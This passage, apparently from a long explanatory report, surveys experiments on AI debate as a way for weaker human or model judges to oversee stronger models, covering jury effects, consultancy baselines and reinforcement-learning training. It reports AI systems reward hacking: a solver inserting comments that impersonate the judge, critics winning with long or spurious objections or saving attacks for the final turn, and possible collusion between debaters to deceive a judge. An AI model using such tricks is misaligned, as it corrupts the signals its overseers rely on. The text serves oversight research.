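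It is also unclear which questions the 1% should be measured over. A judge may be right on 99% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters may end most of their debates on the other 1%. One commenter said the questions relevant to one dispute may make up far less than 1% of all possible questions, in which case Bob could reject every answer Alice needs. Another asked how anyone could measure the judge's error rate on questions without known answers. Someone suggested in reply paying larger teams of experts to find more accurate answers, or raising the allowance until debate stops being useful and then lowering it a little. The second method sets the allowance by whether debate is still useful, so the allowance might not cover all of the judge's mistakes.

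### Why a jury can make a shared bias worse

Voudouris suggests having several people judge each debate. The mathematics behind this dates to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls the first and simplest of its kind. When jurors vote independently, the majority of a large jury is almost certain to be right if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and almost certain to be wrong if the reverse is true.

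| Number of jurors | Majority is right if each juror is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each juror is right 40% of the time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The right-hand column might describe a question on which most people share a misconception. On such a question, adding jurors reduces the chance that a few lucky votes will lead to the right decision. Debaters who can choose where the argument ends will look for these questions, so a jury could do well on ordinary questions and badly in debates.

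Jurors with different backgrounds would help if they had different blind spots. AI jurors may be too similar, since the best jury of three models in *SLMJury* (2026) beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points. Irving and colleagues suggest other remedies, such as giving more weight to people who have judged well before and identifying the kinds of question people judge badly. They would also let debaters argue that a question is too hard to settle, because an admission of ignorance is much safer than a successful lie.

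Even with a good judge, a developer could not call a model safe just because it was trained through debate. According to UK AISI, the developer would also have to show that the model had learned to debate well, that debating well made it honest most of the time, that it would stay honest in use, and that its remaining mistakes could not do serious harm.

### What a court cannot copy

Debate has the opposing sides, less informed judge and cross-examination of a trial, and Irving and colleagues call legal argument a useful analogy. But they propose a stricter rule than a trial's, under which a debater should lose if its opponent exposes one misleading point, even if its other points were convincing. Without this rule, a short debate could not stand in for all the arguments the judge never hears. When a case combines several pieces of weak evidence, debaters can state how confident they are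 in each, so that an opponent wins only by showing that they overstated their confidence in one.

Courts cannot guarantee that the two sides are equally skilled, but an AI debate can use the same model for both. The debate can also be repeated with the speaking order reversed, which is useful because order can affect the verdict. Liu and colleagues' judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. A debater could also see the internal activity behind its opponent's earlier statements. Irving and colleagues think this would make deliberate lies easy to detect, though not necessarily easy to refute.

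Two copies of one model are equally skilled debaters, but both may lack information the judge needs. If the developer never gave the model its internal memos, neither copy can cite them, whereas a court can order the developer to hand them over. The copies are also likely to share errors, so if one makes a false claim, the other may not detect it.

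## Do people and weaker models judge better after a debate?

The proofs about debate assume very capable debaters and a judge who seldom errs. Since 2022, researchers have tested debate with ordinary judges and with debaters told to win but not trained to do so with reinforcement learning. In most of these experiments, the researchers know the right answer, assign one debater to defend it and the other to defend a wrong answer, and count how often the judge picks the right one.

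### Stories the judge has not read

The earliest results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text did no better with the arguments than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), a follow-up by much the same team, added a round of counter-arguments, but judges again performed about the same with or without the arguments.

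In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used longer exchanges and let debaters show the judge short quotations from the text, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories, so judges could rarely guess the answers from general knowledge. The judge could question both sides and ask for another round, which slightly lowered her score. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, and debates were about a third shorter than consultancies.

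When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have been too bad at lying to make consultancy dangerous and too bad at arguing to make debate useful. The mistakes judges made with human debaters and consultants fit that explanation. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a more skilled debater might have found. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilled consultant would be better at this.

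*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested stronger AI debaters on the same kind of stories. The table combines its results with those from Michael and colleagues' human debates.

| Debaters | Judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| AI models | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

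Human judges of AI models were 18 percentage points more accurate after hearing a single consultant, and another ten points more accurate when an opponent was added. Much of their improvement therefore came from hearing a consultant that had read the story and could quote it, even though it lied half the time. The model judge's accuracy rose only six points with the consultant and 22 more with the opponent, which still left it well short of the 92.5% it scored when it could read the story itself.

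The experiment also varied how persuasive the debaters were. In one method, a model wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the debater defending the right answer benefited more than its opponent. However, the judge became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. These results are the best early evidence for Irving and colleagues' claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, but a quotation could often settle the disputes in this experiment.

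### When the judge can see everything

A quotation from a story the judge hasn't seen gives her new information. If she can already see all the evidence, debate can help only by showing her how to interpret it.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy on nine sets of 128 questions. The judge model did better after debate than after consultancy on all nine. But it did clearly better after debate than when answering alone only if the debaters had an article that it could not read. On mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge, where the judge had the same material as the debaters, debate helped little or not at all compared with answering alone. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers train them mostly to answer questions.

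In another test, the AI chose which answer to defend, as a developer's own system would. When the AI argued alone, the judge was as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. When an opponent argued against it, the judge accepted slightly fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when debate helps a judge who sees everything. A stronger model (the proposer) solved a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of that model (the critic) agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

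They scored the judge by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. For each verdict, "right" or "wrong", precision is the share of answers given that verdict that deserved it, and recall is the share of answers deserving it that received it. The two combine as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge who approves all of them is 75% accurate, but has a macro-F1 of only 43 out of 100, because the F1 for wrong answers is zero. A judge who catches 15 of the 25 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects ten right ones is 80% accurate, with a macro-F1 of 73.

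Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models and had no measurable effect for the other two. The 7-point gain comes from rerunning one pair with simpler instructions. In the three pairs that improved, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. The critic therefore made the judge more sensitive, in the mock-jury sense of being better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and not just more sceptical of all answers.

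In the successful pairs, the critic was better at spotting wrong answers than the judge was when it saw only the answer, and the judge checked what the critic said. Judges in these pairs nearly always worked through the problem themselves. In one of the failed pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, and it summarised the disagreement as if it were testimony. Because there were only five pairs, and the two that failed met neither condition, the experiment cannot show whether either condition would be enough alone.

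*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) added mathematics problems in June. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100 for all eight comparisons.

| Task and models (debater, judge) | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic: Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
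| Code: larger Qwen pair | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code: gpt-oss pair | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code: smaller Qwen pair | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths: larger Qwen pair | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths: gpt-oss pair | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths: smaller Qwen pair | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairs of the original experiment, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. A single independent criticism provided nearly all the benefit of a full debate and requires far fewer resources.

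In the mathematics results, debate's advantage also depends on what it is compared with. For the larger Qwen pair, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points but beat showing the judge the answer alone by only 4.9, because hearing the proposer defend its solution made the judge perform worse. For the gpt-oss pair, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points but did no better than showing the judge the answer alone.

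A commenter on the June results objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who give both verdicts about equally often, and that consultancy makes judges agree too much. Elasky and colleagues replied with ordinary accuracy figures. On the five comparisons where debate had helped, accuracy rose by between 2.5 and 10.9 percentage points, which is less than the macro-F1 figures suggest. The commenter also pointed out that a critic who is free to agree is not really an opponent. The set-up is more like a second marker checking an exam than Irving and colleagues' contest.

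The judges also depended heavily on the critic. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on the hardest questions, which explains part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was often rubber-stamping the critic's answer, even though it wrote out its own checks. If so, the judge is only as reliable as the critic, and a deceptive critic could probably mislead it.

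### People who start with the wrong answer

Human judges of real disputes usually have opinions before they hear any argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied whether debate can change wrong opinions. In five experiments with 507 people in total, participants chose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had no text that participants could not see, although the model presumably knew far more about the subject.

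The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false general belief. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to choose the wrong statement about American policy towards them in the 1970s.

| What participants read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |

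Only the first change was statistically significant, which is encouraging, but the two main groups did not start with the same accuracy. If debate had only confused people into guessing at random, accuracy in the first group would still have risen from 41% to about 50%, more than half of the observed gain. Judging from the percentages, this group had about 92 members, too few for a final score of 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. The difference between 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy could also be due to chance.

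The third row shows results for whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. Someone persuaded that supersonic airliners did fly should also realise that an accident in 2000 could have involved a commercial flight. Carro and colleagues take the similar final scores, 57.6% and 58.4%, as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the margin of error for the difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the benefit could just as well have disappeared.

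People who were more confident were right more often. Among those who had read a debate, including those who went on to discuss it in groups, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An overseer could use such ratings to decide which cases need a closer look.

Debate did not consistently improve model judges' accuracy. Without instructions about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% after debate, which could be chance, while GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%. These figures are hard to compare with people's because a judge that starts at 85% can gain at most 15 points and probably already knew many of the facts. The researchers therefore also told models to adopt a true or false general belief, which lowered Sonnet 4's starting accuracy to 52%. Debate then barely changed Sonnet 4's overall accuracy but raised Gemini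 2.5 Pro's from 50% to 60%. A model told to adopt a false belief may only be pretending to hold it.

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), tested people with strong opinions on a more familiar subject, COVID-19. Thirty-four people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics judged factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The AI advisers were all copies of GPT-4o and had reference sources to cite. The participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

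Most of debate's advantage over consultancy came from people with mainstream views, who finished at 71% after debate and 56% after consultancy. Sceptics finished at 69% and 64%, a difference that was not significant. People with mainstream views went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates.

Rahman and colleagues' counts imply that judges followed a consultant about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. The judges therefore learned something from the consultant, but not enough to improve on their first guesses. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* suggests one reason. When people had little confidence in their own view, an AI system persuaded them equally well of true and false claims. True claims also had a smaller advantage over false ones when the persuader was an AI system than when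 it was a person. An overseer who knows little about a subject and hears only one side is in the same position as these people.

### Do several judges do better?

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a jury judges debates better than one person. People voted in small groups, discussed the debate for up to ten minutes with a coordinator, or discussed it with two AI models.

| Method | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
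|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the two voting methods improved significantly, and the researchers calculated both by regrouping answers they had already collected. Weighting votes by confidence produced the best final score, but if there were 72 groups, as the percentages suggest, it beat a simple majority by two groups. Discussion produced no significant further improvement after people had read the debate.

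Discussion among AI judges mostly produced conformity. When all seven judges were copies of the same model, those in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and adopted the right answer 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, these rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of this kind from 58% to 64%. The researchers also gave the judges in those panels different personal backgrounds to imitate, so the improvement might have come from either kind of variety. Requiring three copies of one model to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%.

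Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve the results. Under Condorcet's theorem, we would expect this if the extra judges make the same mistakes as the first three.

### When checking makes things worse

An overseer who distrusts a debate can check some of the facts herself, but checking only a few can mislead her. In a small experiment, AI models debated questions about three invented worlds. The judge could not read the descriptions of these worlds, but could have another model check a limited number of claims against them. A large judge model chose the dishonest debater in 1.9% of debates with no checks, 8.8% with one, 9.4% with two and 5.3% with five. With 20 checks it made no mistakes, but this was tested on far fewer debates.

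Sometimes the judge asked about a claim that was right in substance but wrong in a detail, and lost faith in the honest debater when the answer was "no". Other times it confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of the argument. In the chatbot suit, a judge might verify that the developer had run 10,000 tests of the update and give too little thought to whether any of them involved long conversations.

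In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that people's own research had a similar effect. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

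Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, although their confidence rose more when the answers were right. Many took the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. Their final accuracy was about 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants would have done as well by accepting every answer immediately.

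Unlike that study, a preliminary one tested debate. People who could chat with GPT-3.5 got 69% of similar questions right, or 73% if they also read a short argument for each answer. GPT-3.5 alone got 75%. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which a method of oversight helped human judges do better than they did with only the advice of a frontier model that had chosen its own answer. Their debates had only one turn, so a longer exchange might have worked better.

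### How far ahead can the debaters be?

These experiments suggest that debaters must be more capable than the judge for the judge to learn from them, but not so much more capable that the judge cannot check what they say.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight becomes less successful as the gap in ability between overseer and system widens. They used Elo ratings, a system devised for chess in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. The ratings for general ability came from users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers. Models then competed in four games that represent kinds of oversight, including debate, finding hidden malicious code and a party game about detecting a liar.

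"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimated that an overseer 400 Elo points behind the system it oversees would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other games. The higher rate for debate is weak evidence that it works better, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The estimates also extrapolate from straight lines fitted to the results and assume that the overseer can work through intermediate models in the most effective number of steps.

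Engels and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern on questions designed to catch common misconceptions. Judges improved as their general ability rose, while stronger debaters did not get better at defeating the judge. But the researchers assumed that the two debaters would really oppose each other, and they point out that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### What should an experiment measure?

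A useless method of oversight can score well if it is measured only by the judge's accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the AI system's answer. If the system is right 90% of the time, the judge is too, without any oversight.

They propose measuring how much a system gains by telling the truth. Let p₁ be the probability the judge gives to a system's answer when the system argues for the right one, and p₂ the probability when it argues for the wrong one. The agent score difference is

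log p₁ − log p₂.

Under OpenTrust, the judge gives the system's answer a probability of 1 whether it is right or wrong, so the difference in log probability is zero and the system has no incentive to be honest. If a judge gives a consultant's answer 80% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, the difference is 0.29. In a debate, both answers appear in the same transcript, so a judge who gives the right one 80% must give the wrong one 20%, and the difference is 1.39.

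In a demonstration with 100 school maths problems, debate gave systems the strongest incentive to be truthful, and consultancy gave a weaker incentive than letting the judge answer alone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore consider consultancy too easy a comparison for debate. Kenton and colleagues also call it a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

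The score difference is the better measure for someone who will use the verdicts to train a model, because it shows which behaviour the training would reward. A regulator ruling on a particular claim needs to know how often she will be wrong, and that depends on how many claims are false. Suppose 950 of a developer's 1,000 claims are true, and a regulator using debate is right 84% of the time about true and false claims alike. She will catch 42 of the 50 false claims but also reject 152 true ones. Whether that is better than believing every claim depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and an experiment in which half the answers are wrong cannot settle that.

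A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that most experiments record whether the judge rejected a flawed answer, but not whether she found the flaw. It provides medical, legal, scientific, mathematical and programming solutions in which experts have marked the errors. One set consists of arguments that correctly reject a faulty program but blame the wrong part of it. Most debate experiments would count a judge persuaded by such an argument as correct, but she might well approve the next faulty program if it lacked the feature she had wrongly blamed.

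### From quiz questions to a real system

The experiments in which the judge hasn't read the story resemble a lawsuit after discovery. Both sides have the complete file, the judge has no time to read it, and each side can show her passages that she knows are genuine. For example, if the publishers and OpenAI have the same 20 million conversations, either can answer a misleading extract with a fuller one. There is fairly strong evidence that debate helps in disputes of this kind.

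The evidence that debate helps is much weaker for disputes in which only the developer has the relevant records. In the story experiments, the honest debater had always read the whole text, so nobody had to argue against an opponent who could withhold part of it. The mathematics and programming experiments avoid this problem by showing everyone the same material, but debate helps less reliably in them.

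Quiz questions also have two possible answers, one of which is right, but the chatbot update may have been safe for most people in short conversations and harmful for a few in long ones. Two debaters who must each defend one extreme have no reason to suggest this. Narrower questions, like those a judge could put to a neutral expert, would make the dispute more like the experiments if somebody chose the right ones.

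Even the quiz answers may contain errors, since Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements and no specialists checked them. Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after every debate, so the judges could learn which tricks had worked on them, but regulators rarely get such feedback.

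## Does debate still help once the debaters are trained to win?

A judge who does well when debaters are not trained to win may fail once they are. Training rewards a debater for every favourable verdict, whether it won with evidence or by exploiting a weakness in the judge. If longer objections are more likely to convince the judge, debaters will tend to learn to write them. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that their 2024 comparison gave no direct evidence about debate as a training method, which is how Irving and colleagues had proposed using it.

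In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A frozen judge gives the scores but does not change during training, so it cannot learn to resist a trick that has fooled it many times. Debaters that learn to raise their scores without getting better at the task are reward hacking.

### Practice on stories the judge cannot read

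*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters to win can make a judge more accurate. The debaters could read a short story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. A small model wrote pairs of speeches for the same answer, and the researchers trained it to favour whichever speech left the judge more confident in that answer. This method is simpler than full reinforcement learning. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, further trained on earlier verdicts by human judges.

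Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. When Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants in the same way, the judge accepted the consultants' answers about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories, while the consultants seemed to quote less and repeated themselves more. The consultants' success with the original judge was also a much poorer guide to their success with a different one, which suggests that they had learned the original judge's particular weaknesses.

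The debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because an opponent would expose a lie, but here most of the benefit came from seeing the evidence for both answers.

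### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

The most informative test so far is in Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge stayed fixed during training and could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

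In each debate, one copy of the model wrote a solution and another wrote a critique. The judge then voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was right. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers compared this method with training in which the judge saw only the solution, and with training that rewarded the solver for matching the true answer.

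| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---:|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the true answer | 77.3% |

Debate raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, a gain of 2.1 points, while training with the true answers raised it to 77.3%, a gain of 4.7 points. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap. That figure is uncertain because Kenton and colleagues ran the training with true answers only once. Measured against a run that peaked one point higher, debate would have closed 37% of the gap, and against one that peaked one point lower, 57%.

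The critic's effect after the peak matters more than the 2.1 points. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. A developer can find the peak only by checking the model against correct answers, and a developer who had those would not need an AI judge. On tasks without known answers, the developer has to stop training without knowing where the peak is, and so needs a method that loses little accuracy if training runs too long.

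Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is correct and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that it rejects, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

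An invented example with 70 right solutions and 30 wrong ones shows how approval can rise while reliability falls.

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Total accepted | MCC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before reward hacking | 63 | 6 | 69 | 0.69 |
| After reward hacking | 68 | 24 | 92 | 0.29 |

In the experiment, the judge's MCC declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

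The solver that faced no critic learned crude tricks, such as inserting comments in which it posed as the judge or as a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver that faced a critic did not develop these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

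Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool this judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, making the solver nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and a critic but no reply. The reply made no difference with the stronger judge, much as rebuttals added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' debates between untrained debaters.

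### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic's objections grew longer and longer. The judge was biased towards long texts, so the critic won almost every debate and the solver's accuracy collapsed.

A critic that nearly always wins leaves the solver with almost nothing to learn from. Suppose the solver gets one point per approval, and the judge approves 80% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones. A right solution then earns 0.4 points more on average than a wrong one. If the critic drives those approval rates down to 2% and 1%, the gap shrinks to 0.01 points, which is easily lost in the random variation between the judge's votes.

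Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept the game balanced enough for the solver to learn, although the critic sometimes dominated at 150. The critic could still reason privately at any length. But with a strict limit, the judge may approve a subtle mistake that a fuller explanation would have exposed. A critic can point out a division by zero in one sentence, but might need a page to show why a set of safety tests would miss a rare failure. Even so, Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

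The word limit did not make the critic honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, because objecting earned more reward. It pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers.

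In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they can tolerate this because they would deploy only the solver's first answer and throw away the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. A critic may even lie, as long as the solver learns to give better answers. That reasoning suits a developer training a model, but a regulator who wanted to read the debate and rule on a particular claim would have to work out which objections to believe.

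Even a critic that recognises the truth may struggle to convince the judge of it. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train critics. One critic learned reasonably well to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Another, rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict, improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too erratic for the critic to learn from.

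### Why similar experiments disagree

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics, and the solver became more accurate. But the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver could presumably still improve because the judge still accepted correct solutions somewhat more often than wrong ones. So a judge can be useful for training even as its individual verdicts become less trustworthy.

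Kenton and colleagues suggest that problem difficulty explains part of the difference. The model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems before training, so it had less mathematics left to learn. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and also gave the critic a much tighter word limit.

Another experiment gives reason to doubt that the critic needs training at all. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used selection in place of training, which takes more computing. For each of 28 questions, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver always submitted the most convincing of several solutions and the critic the most damaging of several critiques. On programming problems, when there was no critic, selecting the solutions that a weak judge found most convincing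 lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this drop, but selecting the most damaging critiques brought almost no further improvement.

By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. This may be because training lets the solver carry a trick from one question to the next, whereas selection works on each question separately. They also found that ways of convincing the judge transferred to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. A fixed critic might therefore cope with selection but fail against a solver that has practised on thousands of problems. Arcadia Alignment calls its own result on training the critic inconclusive.

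One of its examples also shows how a critic can win for the wrong reason. A program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a star-shaped network. For a centre with two arms, each one step long, the formula gives 6. The correct figure is 5, because the first move reaches one tip, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other tip takes three more moves on average. A weak critic also calculated 6, so it found no error there, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critic miscalculated the figure as 4, but its calculation still persuaded the judge that the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

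*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that training without an opponent can go badly. A small model answered school maths problems without reasoning them through, judged its own answers and learned from those judgements. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Even when three judges from different model families had to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

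The gap was so large partly because the model got so many answers wrong. A judge's approval rate can exceed the model's accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, which is 80 points for a model that is right 20% of the time. When Zhou let the model reason and it got 84% right, the gap after training was only about 9 points. Kenton and colleagues' solver was right more than 70% of the time at its peak, so the gap at that point had to be under 30 points.

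Zhou's remedy was to make the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou only told it to recompute the solution. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself. When Zhou tried the same remedy on programming problems, a smaller judge that usually got them wrong did slightly worse. So the method is of little use to an overseer who cannot do the task. Developers can also screen judges before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which known weaknesses of an AI judge a model will learn to exploit, though a model could still discover a new one.

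In the least successful experiment, reported in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small models in prover-estimator debate, using questions about long passages. In this kind of debate, the prover splits a claim into subclaims and the estimator judges how likely each one is to be true. Training did not make the estimator's probabilities reliably more accurate, and it barely changed the prover. In one published debate, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

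Guan and Hou blame their result on a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, but they do not think the result refutes the theory. Their models could not reliably split a claim into sensible parts even when neither debater was trying to hide a flaw, so the experiment did not test whether the protocol can handle obfuscated arguments.

| Experiment | Task | Debaters | Judge |
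|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Stories hidden from the judge | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 Turbo, trained on human verdicts |
| Kenton and colleagues | Hard competition maths | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Wells and colleagues | Easier competition maths | Qwen3 30B | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model |
| Arcadia Alignment | Programming, visual puzzles, formal proofs | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mainly Qwen3.6 35B |
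| Guan and Hou | Long reading passages | Llama models, 1B to 8B | GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash |

(The figures with a B give a model's size in billions of weights.)

The experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. Researchers would have to vary one at a time, for example by rerunning Kenton and colleagues' debates with easier problems or a different judge.

### Tasks, judges and motives that remain untested

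All these experiments used questions with known answers, so they did not cover work such as open-ended research or deciding whether a chatbot handled a distressed user well. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find persuasive nonsense harder to recognise in such work than in mathematics. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models on these tasks and using the verdicts of a more powerful judge, kept out of the training, in place of known answers, although that judge's mistakes would then make the measurement less accurate.

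No human judged the debates during training in any of these experiments. The obvious obstacle is time. If a training run needed 50,000 debates and a person took ten minutes to judge each, the judging would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Arnesen and colleagues came closest by training their AI judge on human verdicts. But debaters trained against an AI judge learn that judge's weaknesses, which differ from those of people.

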